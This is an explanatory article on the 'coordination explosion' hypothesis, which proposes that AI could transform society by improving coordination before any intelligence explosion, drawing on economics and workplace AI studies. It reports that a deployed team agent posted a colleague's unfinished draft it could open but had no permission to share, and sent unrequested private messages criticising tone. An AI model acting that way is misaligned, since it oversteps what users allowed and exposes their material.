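# Coordination explosion: could AI transform society through better coordination before any intelligence explosion?

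## What a coordination explosion is and how it differs from an intelligence explosion

A coordination explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence rapidly makes people and organisations across a whole society better at acting together. The AI systems would gather what many people know, combine it, get it to whoever needs it, and help arrange joint work. They would not have to outthink people or design better AI systems. The idea in this form comes from *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion...?*, a short post that the user tailcalled published on the discussion forum LessWrong on 5 March 2023. The name alludes to the much older idea of an "intelligence explosion", and the post's point is mostly the contrast between the two.

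### The intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) considered a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than its makers could. Good concluded that this would cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The phrase now means a rapid acceleration of AI capability driven by AI systems doing the research that improves AI.

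The central process in an intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement, in which one AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one in turn. Writers differ on how much of the work the AI must do for the term to apply. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for everything from humans doing nearly all the work with some AI help to AI doing all of it, and includes loops whose gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses it only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". By Ord's definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening, though slowly, since AI systems help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them.

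A turning loop need not explode. In the standard model that Ord sets out, *A* stands for AI capability, and its rate of growth depends on its own level:

dA/dt = kAʳ

How growth behaves depends on the exponent r. When r is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the speed of improvement, so growth is slower than exponential. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. When r is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the speed, and the growth curve rises towards infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real AI to follow that curve all the way, because some limit would intervene first. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines an "explosion" more loosely, requiring only exponential growth, but AI researchers remain divided on whether even that is possible.

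### Transformative AI

According to the post, the coordination phase would bring "a sort of transformative artificial intelligence". Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't compare AI with human minds, so a system could lack many human abilities and still qualify if the abilities it did have changed the world enough. In one of Karnofsky's examples, which is close to the coordination hypothesis, AI might reduce the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data and so bring a leap in surveillance. Karnofsky left open whether that would count as transformative, since it would depend on how events unfolded.

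This is a very high bar, and readers tend to underestimate it. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker for which Karnofsky was writing, later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because so many commentators call AI a "4th industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to clear this up by splitting the term into three levels. All three levels involve change that no group could undo in practice, even if it had the will, the knowledge and the resources.

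| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, typically with a pervasive rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The basic measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

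Karnofsky's bar is the bottom row. Which row the coordination hypothesis needs to reach is less obvious.

### The LessWrong post

The author calls the post a "musing that I wanted to throw out there" and argues from what language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, seemed to be good at in early 2023. The post contains no data or model.

The traditional worry is that an AI system grows rapidly in intelligence and then makes huge changes by small and subtle means, such as bioengineering or hacking. The means are small in that the AI moves very little matter, and subtle in that it has to get many details right from a distance. Nobody regulates small actions very tightly, so the huge changes would largely escape regulation too.

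Language models led tailcalled to a different conclusion. They were quickly getting better at gathering information from messy sources, processing it in a commonsense way and delivering it to people. In tailcalled's view, these skills looked useful for helping people act together but unlikely to carry over to bioengineering or hacking, which require generating new capabilities. A commenter disagreed about hacking, arguing that an AI can practise on code against itself much as it can at chess.

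The post's one worked example is a software company that installs an AI system to watch its developers work. When a developer fixes a bug, the system records how. When another developer later hits a similar bug, the system passes on the fix. Neither developer has to write anything down, search for anything or know that the other exists. A coordination explosion would extend this from bugs to people's experiences and actions in general. People would have the information they needed when they made a decision, and most of the effort they now put into creating, spreading and collecting information would become unnecessary.

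The opposite scenario is a coordination implosion. Some people argue that AI systems make too many errors to be of much use except for things like spam, which makes it harder for people to act together. The post gives thin reasons for doubting this scenario: many people are working to make the technology useful, and "a bit of rationing" might keep spam at a workable level. Plenty of people have worked hard on technologies that disappointed, so the number of people trying is weak evidence, and it remains unclear whether AI will help or hinder coordination.

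The author expects privacy concerns to work against such systems, because they work better the more they intrude and people will resist that. The author concludes only that an intermediate phase of this kind is worth keeping in mind, and that an intelligence explosion may or may not follow it.

### Four claims

The hypothesis runs together four claims that could be true or false separately:

1. AI sharply lowers coordination costs, meaning the time, effort and error involved in fitting many people's work or decisions together.
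2. The result is transformative.
3. It needs no recursive self-improvement.
4. It comes before any intelligence explosion.

Coordination might become much easier but only make offices run more smoothly, leaving society mostly unchanged. Or coordination might change radically only after an intelligence explosion, as one of its many effects.

Coordination costs are hard to measure. One commenter on the post proposed tracking the volume of text people exchange, the number of messages, or the number of contacts they maintain. But spam also raises the volume of messages, so these figures could rise in either a coordination explosion or an implosion. A measure closer to the definition would be how long a developer spends on a bug that a colleague has already solved, or how often two teams unknowingly do the same work.

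The software example does little to establish whether the result would be transformative. A tool that saves developers from solving the same bug twice is a modest gain in one trade, and the hypothesis requires similar gains in most trades at roughly the same time. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest looking for a pervasive rise in productivity, though this would indicate change on the level of electricity, not the industrial revolution. They find no clear evidence that any single technology has produced the more radical kind of change alone. Clusters of technologies seem to have done it, perhaps together with other changes in society. They point out that AI may itself be a cluster, but better information handling is only one part of it. So electricity seems the fairer comparison for what tailcalled describes, and the hypothesis would need a good deal more support to meet Karnofsky's definition.

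Whether a coordination explosion could happen without recursive self-improvement depends on how recursive self-improvement is defined. If Ord's broad definition is right, recursive self-improvement has already begun, and a coordination explosion could no longer happen in a world without it. The claim then makes sense only as a claim about causes, that coordination would improve even if AI systems stopped getting more capable, because people would keep finding better ways to use the existing ones.

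*From AGI to ASI* (2026) complicates this distinction by listing three mechanisms of recursive improvement: AI that produces better code and designs for the next generation, a mechanism that works through data, and repeated gains from division of labour and specialisation among many AI agents. These agents are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act on their own. By that list, agents that learn to work together better could themselves be an instance of recursive self-improvement, which blurs the line between the two explosions. The clearest way to separate them is probably by what the work produces. If well-coordinated agents do AI research and the next AI systems are more capable as a result, that belongs to an intelligence explosion, however much of the gain came from teamwork. Using agents to run a supply chain or a hospital's appointments does not. The same tool can do both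 jobs, since the bug-recording system would speed up AI research if the software company were an AI company.

A coordination explosion might not come before an intelligence explosion. tailcalled writes only that there "may" be an intermediate phase, and another commenter argues that coordination problems are likely to be the last problems to be solved, if they are solved at all, because people have tried very hard for a very long time to solve them. The historical evidence is inconclusive. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that a technology can transform one domain and never lead to anything broader, as with nuclear weapons, and that radical change could also arrive without milder changes before it. They call the question underexplored. AI already helps with AI research, so "first" has to mean before AI progress becomes explosive, not before AI starts contributing to it.

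### Two kinds of coordination failure

The post's author and the sceptical commenter may be talking about different things. People fail to act together for two different reasons, and AI that processes information affects them very differently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses "miscoordination" for cases where everyone has the same goal but they still fail to fit their actions together, and "conflict" for cases where the parties want different things and end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others.

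Drivers miscoordinate when some keep left and others keep right, even though either rule is safe if everyone follows it. Hammond and colleagues tested a version of this problem with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They trained one copy on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. When the two shared a simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each copy had learned its own rule properly and had the goal of letting the ambulance through, but neither had information about which rule the other was following.

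Communication usually prevents this sort of failure. If one driver announces which side they will drive on, the others follow, because nobody gains by lying or by choosing the other side. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, except where there is no time to communicate or doing so takes too many resources. The bug-recording system addresses the same kind of failure. A fix exists and everyone would like the next developer to have it, so it only has to reach them.

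Conflict does not yield so easily. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that takes its name from a story about two arrested bank robbers, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) has a gentler version. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each would rather have two caps than one, and any cap rather than none. Each must choose whether to hand over a cap or keep it, without being able to make the choice depend on what the other does. Suppose that a person's own cap is worth 1 to them and the other's cap is worth 2. The payoffs, with Bill's first, are:

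| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Rose keeps, Bill gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping is better for Bill either way, and the same reasoning holds for Rose, so both keep their caps and get 1 each when they could have had 2 each by both giving. Any game has this structure if T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to cheat a cooperator (here 3), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (2), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the payoff of the lone cooperator (0).

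More information does not help Bill and Rose. The argument requires only that each knows their own payoffs, and it still holds if each also knows exactly what the other wants. A binding agreement to swap would help, and so would the prospect of many more swaps, which would let each punish the other for cheating.

AI might supply some of this. Hammond and colleagues suggest that it could search for compromises that people have missed, monitor agreements or act as a mediator. But people can also use it to pursue their own interests more efficiently. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. The assistant processes information very well but leaves other people unable to get a table. For this reason, they warn that more capable AI may make conflicts worse, although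 they expect it to make miscoordination rarer.

The post's argument therefore deals with missing information and almost ignores clashing interests, while the long history of failure the commenter describes fits clashing interests better. The post and the commenter could both be right. In practice the two problems are hard to separate, because people on the same side rarely want exactly the same thing. The developers in the software company and their employer all want fewer bugs. But a system that records how each bug was fixed can also record who caused it and how long the repair took, and a developer who expects the employer to read those records has a reason to keep some fixes out of them.

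## How AI could gather and deliver knowledge inside organisations

The bug-recording system addresses an old problem in economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that the knowledge a society needs to use its resources well never exists in one place. Different people hold pieces of it, which are incomplete and often contradict each other. Hayek was thinking mainly of knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", rather than scientific knowledge, which a panel of experts might hold. One person knows of an idle machine, another of surplus stock that could fill a gap in supplies, and a shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty.

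Hayek saw two ways to put such knowledge to use. People could send it all to a central authority, which would then issue orders. Or they could keep making their own decisions and receive only the extra information they needed to coordinate with everyone else. Hayek thought the first way would fail because people would have to turn their knowledge into statistics before sending it, and statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details that may affect the right decision. The second way already works through prices, and Hayek was impressed by how little each person needs to know for it to work. If a source of tin dries up, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without knowing why.

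Inside a company, a bug fix has no price, and a price wouldn't help much anyway, because the next developer needs the fix itself rather than a signal of its scarcity. Companies instead share knowledge through meetings, manuals, managers and asking around, all of which take up people's time. Language models can read the messy text in which people record what they know, so nobody would have to reduce it to statistics first. That weakens Hayek's objection to gathering knowledge in one place, although a lot can still go wrong in the process.

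### From one developer to another

Suppose a developer, Ana, finds that a payments program crashes whenever a customer's name contains an accented letter, and fixes it by changing two lines of code. Two months later Ben, on another team, runs into the same crash in the invoicing program. Ana's fix has to pass through four steps to reach him.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Ana's fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
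| Recording | Messages, code changes, test results | A record of the problem, what someone did about it and whether it worked | The crash, the two changed lines and a passing test |
| Combining | Many such records | A general pattern, with some sign of how far to trust it | Eleven similar crashes, nine of which the same change cured |
| Deciding who needs it | The pattern, plus what each person is working on | A match between a piece of knowledge and a person | Ben, whose program has begun to crash in the same way |
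| Delivering | The match | A suggestion that arrives while it can still change what the person does | A note beside Ben's code, with a link to Ana's change |

A recent deployment at Google shows how these steps can fail. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes Team Agent, an AI agent that worked in the group chats, documents, code and bug trackers of more than 20 teams over five months. It had its own account and could act unprompted. The teams and the agent exchanged over 41,000 conversational turns, and the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. They deliberately chose both fans and critics and did not measure output, so the study gives good evidence of what can go right or wrong but little evidence of how often it does.

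Recording fails when the useful information never appears on a screen. Ana may have found the cause by talking to a colleague at lunch, or after trying three changes that didn't work. The record will then contain the two lines but not the reasoning Ben needs to judge whether they apply.

An AI system could also draw out knowledge that people don't volunteer. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this with 48 students in 17 teams over five weeks. Eight teams had an AI teammate that invited quiet members to speak and pointed out overlooked contributions. The other nine had one that challenged the group when it agreed too quickly. Students rated the inviting agent less helpful than the challenging one in every session that the researchers analysed. But students with the inviting agent rated their own teams lower than the others did at the start, and higher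 by the end, on how well they combined ideas, built on them and dealt with disagreements.

The inviting agent may have taken time to work, or the teams may have bonded over an agent that one student called an "annoying cheerleader". Teams that rated their agent least helpful tended to improve most, which fits the second explanation. The teams chatted for only about ten minutes a week, and the researchers did not measure whether the quiet members' contributions improved the work.

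Combining records goes wrong when the system can't tell good ones from bad ones. Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current and authoritative. It cited stale or speculative notes as settled in live discussions, and it mistook successive versions of a document for contradictions. One team found a document covered in comments about these false errors one morning, and many of its developers lost working time to them. The two lines in Ana's fix could also become useless or harmful if the company later replaces the code that reads text, and nothing in the original record would show this.

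Records of what worked help with this. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied an AI assistant for customer support, where almost all the work happens in typed chats and the firm can track whether each chat solved the problem. The assistant's makers trained it on past chats labelled with their outcomes and gave extra weight to those of top performers. When it had too few examples of a topic, it might make no suggestion, which is better than a confident guess. A commenter on *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion...?* proposed a check that needs no central judge. Anyone could add a statement to a shared network, other people could stake their reputation on it by signing it, and each reader would decide whose signatures to trust. This would protect Ben from an outdated fix only if people kept their signatures up to date.

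Deciding who needs a piece of knowledge requires understanding the people as well as the problem. Team Agent sometimes managed it. When a technical lead asked about design documents, it found one that an engineer had posted a month earlier and that was now buried in the chat, and the lead approved it. But it also tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. In another team, when a member remarked that a poster was coming along well, the agent posted a link to the unfinished draft, which its owner didn't want anyone to see yet. The agent could open the file because it was in the team's folder, but a human colleague would have understood that having access didn't mean having permission to share it.

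*The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) describes a similar blind spot in current AI models. When they need something, they go back to whoever started the task, even if someone else is the right person to ask. Ben's case is easier than most because software can detect a crashing program, whereas many needs leave no trace, particularly those that people haven't noticed or would rather not admit to.

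Even a correct match doesn't help if people ignore it or it gets in their way. Team Agent turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened. It interrupted lively debates with offers to arrange a meeting, which somebody then had to decline. One participant described a "bystander effect": when someone asked for help in the chat and the agent reacted, colleagues assumed the problem was in hand and said nothing, so the person got less help than before. Another learned early on not to trust the agent and began to ignore it, including its good suggestions. Team Agent was better at directing discussions. In one channel with 1,500 members, it persuaded two people who were dominating the conversation to move to a side thread.

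The support assistant avoided most of these troubles because it showed its suggestions only to the support worker, during the chat, and the worker could edit or ignore them. Mollick distinguishes AI that participates in the work from AI that serves as shared infrastructure through which people work. The note beside Ben's code is the second kind. Only Ben sees it, so it can't mislead his colleagues into thinking he has help.

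### Passing on the experts' habits

The support assistant also provides the best evidence that the mechanism can raise output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses on behalf of a large software firm. Managers at the firm already met with each worker weekly and might pass on the solution to a new software bug, which the bug-recording system would do automatically.

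The firm introduced the assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Workers got it at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in output between those who had it and those who didn't. Access raised the number of problems a worker solved per hour by 15 percent on average, from 2 to about 2.3. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained 30 percent. Workers with two months in the job did as well with the assistant as workers with more than six months did without it. Managers chose who got access first, which could have biased the comparison, but a small randomised pilot and several statistical checks also showed gains.

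Knowledge seems to have passed from some workers to others. The messages of weaker workers came to resemble those of stronger ones. When technical faults cut off the suggestions, workers who had been using the assistant were still more productive than before they had it, so they had evidently learned something. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems. Like Ana's bug, these seldom come up for any one worker but come up often enough across the firm to give the system examples.

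The most skilled workers gained little. They became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly. Even so, they followed the suggestions more and more closely. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, also reports evidence that AI can disrupt how top performers work. This is a problem for other workers too, because the assistant learns from the top performers' chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if top performers contribute fewer solutions of their own, later versions of the assistant may be worse at handling new problems.

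Support workers also work alone, and the quality of one worker's output has no direct effect on another's. So the study shows that AI can spread know-how among people who do the same job. Coordinating people with different jobs is harder, and the evidence that AI can help with that is weaker.

### Faster email, unchanged meetings

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 7,137 workers in 66 large firms, run between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which builds a language model into email, documents and video meetings. It could summarise an email thread, draft a reply, or answer a question about the last ten minutes of a meeting. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

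Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. Many workers rarely opened it, though. Among those who used it in at least half the weeks because they had been given access, the saving was 3.6 hours, or 31 percent. They answered about as many conversations as before, in less time.

Time in meetings did not change significantly, although meetings were where workers used Copilot most. Dillon and colleagues favour the explanation that workers can reorganise their inboxes on their own, but to shorten a meeting they need everyone in it to agree. Workers with Copilot did become slightly more likely to join meetings late or leave early, which requires nobody's agreement. Another possible explanation is that meetings became more productive and people therefore found more to do in them, so the two effects cancelled out. Dillon and colleagues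 doubt this because the types of meeting should then have changed, and they hardly did.

One exception was that regular Copilot users finished documents with several authors about 25 percent faster, saving roughly three days on a twelve-day job, while the documents they wrote alone took as long as before. Dillon and colleagues suggest that Copilot may have made it easier to keep up with colleagues' edits and unfinished tasks. The estimate is imprecise, but this is the kind of saving in coordination that the coordination explosion hypothesis predicts.

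The trial could hardly have detected a company-wide change, because the typical worker had only one close colleague with Copilot. The effects did not differ significantly for workers with more such colleagues, but even in that group only 37 percent of close colleagues had the tool on average. The firm's actions seem to have mattered more than the tool's capabilities. Workers with access opened Copilot in about 6 percent of weeks in the firm with the lowest use and 75 percent in the firm with the highest. A worker's firm predicted use far better than the worker's industry or previous habits did.

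AI systems have become far more capable since then, and the gap between individuals and organisations seems to have widened. Mollick wrote in November 2026 that executives at very different companies were telling him the same story. A few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive than they were a year earlier. They finish projects that used to occupy dozens of people for months, and they do work that belongs to the legal, marketing and sales departments. Their companies have not sped up to match, and people there are fighting and arguing urgently over how to coordinate work when three people can do the job of a department.

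Mollick attributes much of this to AI products being designed to serve one person at a time. If a company's 10,000 employees each have a powerful AI system, the company has 10,000 private accounts and no advantage as an organisation. Whatever Ana's AI system learns from fixing the bug stays in her account, so the process stops before the second of the four steps.

The figures of ten to a hundred times are hard to take at face value because they come from executives' accounts of their own companies, not measurements. The pattern is more believable because it matches the randomised trial, where work that people can speed up alone speeds up first and joint work lags behind. Faster individuals may even make coordination harder for a while. If Ana's team goes from changing its software every month to changing it every day, every team that depends on that software has thirty times as many changes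 to keep up with.

### Who ends up with the knowledge

Ana's fix could reach Ben without going through a manager. But the same records would also let headquarters see what everyone was doing, which reopens the choice between Hayek's two ways of using knowledge. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI tips the balance towards the centre. It turns know-how that used to exist only in people's heads into something a company can own and move around, and it lets headquarters process far more information. The person on the spot then loses the informational advantage that was Hayek's reason for leaving decisions to them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and less freedom for local managers.

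Goldfarb replies to them in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge could just as well flow outwards. In a franchise, much of the unwritten knowledge about marketing and supply chains is at headquarters, while local outlets follow a manual. With good enough AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. This argument depends on powerful AI being widely available, which past computing technologies give some reason to expect.

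Both could be right about different people. Goldfarb's case is strongest for people who can set up on their own. Inside a company, the employer usually owns the records and decides who may search them, which favours Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's case. Hayek's objection still partly applies there, since it was mostly about knowledge that changes from day to day. Team Agent tends to quote old notes as if they were current. Hayek would have expected a central planner to make this kind of mistake, and headquarters would make it too if it relied on the same records.

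### Privacy

Every step works better with more information about people. To pass on Ana's fix, the system needs the error, the new code and the test result. To capture why the fix worked, it also needs Ana's messages and failed attempts. It also has to monitor Ben continuously, because Ben could hit a bug at any time. For the system to favour good developers' fixes, as the support assistant favoured top performers' chats, someone has to rank the developers. The company could also use all this information to appraise its staff in detail.

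In the support centre, much of this monitoring was routine. The firm already measured how long workers took over each chat, and managers estimated that bonuses for hitting targets such as chats per hour made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical worker's pay. The teams at Google were less comfortable, even though, according to Qadri and colleagues, Team Agent gathered and stored data in much the same way as the company's email and chat systems. One participant said "it feels like big brother". Unlike those systems, Team Agent took part in the conversation. It sent people private messages about their tone, in one case criticising a sarcastic joke, and another participant came to feel they had to sound positive all the time.

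Some people reacted by moving discussions about hiring to chats that the agent couldn't read. Others set up private chats just to keep some autonomy, and one participant suspected that the whole team was using its main chat less. This quiet resistance damages the mechanism at the first step, because the records no longer contain what people say elsewhere. The loss is probably worse than the number of missing messages suggests, because people are most likely to hide their candid remarks, and a remark such as "that fix is a hack, don't reuse it" may be just what Ben needs.

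Team Agent came with several protections. Each team member signed a consent form before the agent joined the team, and an administrator chose which folders it could open by default. Anyone could add #NoAgent to a message, document or bug to stop the agent from reading it. Teams could list the people it was allowed to message privately, and it could not use private conversations when it spoke in the group.

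These protections didn't always work, and one of them made the agent less useful. One participant complained about receiving private messages and didn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to them, so the list had evidently failed in that case. A good project manager acts on things heard in confidence without repeating them, but the barrier between private and group conversations prevented the agent from doing this. Loosening the barrier would require the agent to judge what it may disclose, and one participant pointed out that even engineers sometimes get this wrong.

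Qadri and colleagues recommend letting each team decide whether to adopt an agent, then starting the agent on narrow tasks and giving it more freedom only as it proves reliable. Their interviews give some support to this. Participants who felt they had a say tended to forgive the agent's mistakes, while one who felt it had been "thrust upon us" resented nearly everything it did. But if teams can refuse, some will, and the company's records will lack information from those teams.

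Another approach is to collect less. Dillon and colleagues tracked the habits of thousands of workers from the times at which they opened emails or joined meetings, without seeing the content. Such data can show how people spend their time, but it can't convey a bug fix. A company could instead remove the names. Ben needs the two lines and the evidence that they work, and may never need to know that they came from Ana. But then the system couldn't give more weight to better developers, Ben couldn't ask Ana a question, and on a small team everyone would recognise Ana's code anyway.

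Mollick thinks any worker would ask whether an AI teammate is loyal to them, their boss, the company, or rules that its maker wrote, and none of this answers that question. An employer could promise never to use the records in decisions about pay or dismissal, but workers have little reason to rely on that promise if the employer can withdraw it once the records exist.

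## Why coordination limits the size of organisations, and what would happen if AI removed the limit

If companies overcame these problems, so that every fix reached whoever needed it, a company twice as large would have twice as many fixes to share and should do better. By the same reasoning, a single company that employed everyone should do best of all. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why no such company exists, and economists have been refining the answer ever since.

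Prices can coordinate people without anyone giving orders, so Coase first had to explain why firms exist at all. He argued that using prices takes work, because a buyer has to find out the going prices and negotiate a separate contract for every exchange. An employer makes one contract with each worker, who agrees to follow instructions within certain limits, and the employer settles the details later. When Ben's invoicing program crashes, his manager can tell him to fix it without inviting bids for the job.

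Giving orders also has costs, and each extra activity tends to be harder to organise than the last as a firm grows. Managers make more mistakes about how to use people and materials, especially when the firm works in many places, makes many different things or faces prices that change often. Coase added that a large firm may have to pay its workers more if they value the advantages besides pay of working for a small one. A firm therefore grows until organising one more exchange internally would cost as much as making it on the open market or leaving it to another firm.

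New technology can affect both sides of this comparison. The telephone made it easier to manage a distant factory, but also to buy from a distant supplier. Coase pointed out in a footnote that the telephone would make firms smaller if it cut the cost of using the market by more than the cost of managing. Similarly, an AI system that passes on bug fixes lets a company manage more people, but one that finds contractors and agrees terms with them lets it employ fewer. Easier coordination could therefore produce either larger organisations or smaller ones.

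### Who learns and who decides

Managers' limited attention is one reason large firms are hard to run. In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, Garicano (2000) explained hierarchy as a way to save that attention. Ordinary workers learn to solve common problems, and they pass unusual ones up to specialists, so the specialists spend no time on routine work.

Suppose each worker meets ten problems a day and a manager has time to answer twenty questions a day. If workers can solve nine of their ten problems, each asks one question, and the manager can support twenty workers. If they can solve only eight, each asks two, and the manager can support ten. The firm can train workers so that they ask fewer questions or hire more managers to answer them, depending on which is cheaper.

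Computers have made it easier both to look up information and to communicate. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) argued in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* that computers have therefore had opposite effects on different jobs. A nurse can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a highly skilled physician, because information is easy to look up. An ambassador a century ago could decide matters of war and peace, because consulting the government at home was so difficult. Once that became easy, the government took those decisions back.

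They tested the idea on manufacturing firms in America and Europe. Plant managers had more freedom over investment, hiring and new products when their firms had software that combined data on orders, stocks and machine failures. Workers with computer-aided design and manufacturing tools had more say over their own tasks, and their managers could supervise more people. Plant managers and workers both had less freedom in firms with internal computer networks, which make it easier to ask questions and give instructions.

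These are correlations, and a firm that already wanted to decentralise might have bought different software. Bloom and colleagues therefore used differences in technology that had little to do with how a firm wanted to organise itself. Firms nearer to Walldorf, the German town where the leading maker of the joined-up software began, were more likely to have it, and telephone regulation made internal networks cheaper in some countries than in others. Relying on these differences made the results stronger.

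A language model is both kinds of technology, since people can use it to look things up and to keep track of one another. Goldfarb's restaurant owner is like the nurse, and a local manager whose unwritten knowledge ends up in the company's records is like the ambassador. AI therefore seems unlikely to shift all decisions in the same direction.

### When the workers are AI agents

In all of this, AI helps people whose attention remains scarce. AI agents that do the work themselves may not have the same limits. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that the obstacles to ever larger firms seem to be human limitations. People communicate slowly and know more than they can put into words. Most dislike work to some degree, so someone has to check that they are doing it. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their developers could in principle train them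 not to shirk.

A firm of agents might also get cheaper to run as it grew. Its agents produce data that developers can use to improve them, and the firm can copy each improvement to every agent. If costs fall with size, the largest firm can undercut the rest, and the industry tends to become more concentrated.

The point about shirking is weaker than the one about communication. Hadfield and Koh themselves stress that developers can't be sure what goal an agent has learned to pursue. A firm would have to supervise an agent with the wrong goal at least as closely as a lazy employee, which would take up the attention the firm hoped to save.

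### A formula for the best size of a firm

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper by economists and AI researchers at Google DeepMind, turns these ideas into a mathematical model. Every worker in the model, human or AI, has two separate kinds of capability. Competence is how well the worker does particular tasks, such as coding or writing. Coordination is how well the worker's output holds up as the number of colleagues grows. It covers communication, a shared understanding of norms, and how far the worker's interests match the firm's.

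Two people building a software product side by side can both keep the whole design in mind. Twenty people in several subteams spend more time in meetings, lose details when they hand work over and begin to favour their own subteam's goals. These are coordination problems, and they can arise even if the twenty are just as good at coding as the first two.

For a firm of m workers with total output F, the model gives output per worker as:

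F/m = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^y∗ × 1/(1+m)

L is the firm's competence, y∗ is the average coordination of its workers, and φ determines how much they gain from dividing up the work. Imas and colleagues set φ at 1.75. The table applies the formula to coders with a competence of 1.8 and a coordination of 0.75.

| Term | What it represents | 6 coders | 12 coders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L | Competence | 1.8 | 1.8 |
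| e^(φm/(1+m)) | Gains from dividing up the work | 4.48 | 5.03 |
| (1+m)^y∗ | Gains from building on colleagues' work | 4.30 | 6.85 |
| 1/(1+m) | Attention split among colleagues | 0.143 | 0.077 |
| F/m | Output per worker | 5.0 | 4.8 |

Doubling the firm from six people to twelve raises the gains from dividing up the work by only 12 percent, because six people have already split the job quite finely. The product of the two terms below it falls by 14 percent. Output per person therefore falls slightly, so twelve coders produce more in two firms of six than in one firm of twelve.

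To find the best size for any level of coordination, take the logarithm of the formula, which turns the products into sums:

ln(F/m) = ln L + φm/(1+m) − (1 − y∗) ln(1+m)

Output per worker peaks where the slope of this expression with respect to m is zero:

φ/(1+m)² − (1 − y∗)/(1+m) = 0

Multiplying through by (1+m)² gives φ = (1 − y∗)(1+m), and so the best size is:

m∗ = φ/(1 − y∗) − 1

Making every worker ten times better at coding would multiply output by ten at every size, so the best size would stay the same. Only coordination changes the best size, and the effect becomes very steep as y∗ approaches 1.

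| Average coordination y∗ | Best size m∗ | Output per worker at that size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 × L |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 × L |
| 0.97 | 57 | 4.9 × L |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 × L |
| 1 | No limit | Approaches 5.75 × L |
| Above 1 | No limit | Grows without limit |

At exactly 1, a larger firm always does better, but the improvements shrink towards zero. Above 1, what workers gain from one another outweighs the strain on their attention at every size, and output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. Imas and colleagues call AI above this threshold "supercooperative".

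The paper gives some reasons to think AI could reach the threshold when people can't. Copies of one model share the same internal representations, can hand over their complete working state instead of a summary, and can pursue a common objective. Whether they will reach the threshold is an empirical question, and in the measurements the paper cites, current agent teams fall well below it.

### Fourteen workers

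The model's main example is an economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. Both groups score 0.75 for coordination. The coordinators score only 1 for each task but 0.97 for coordination.

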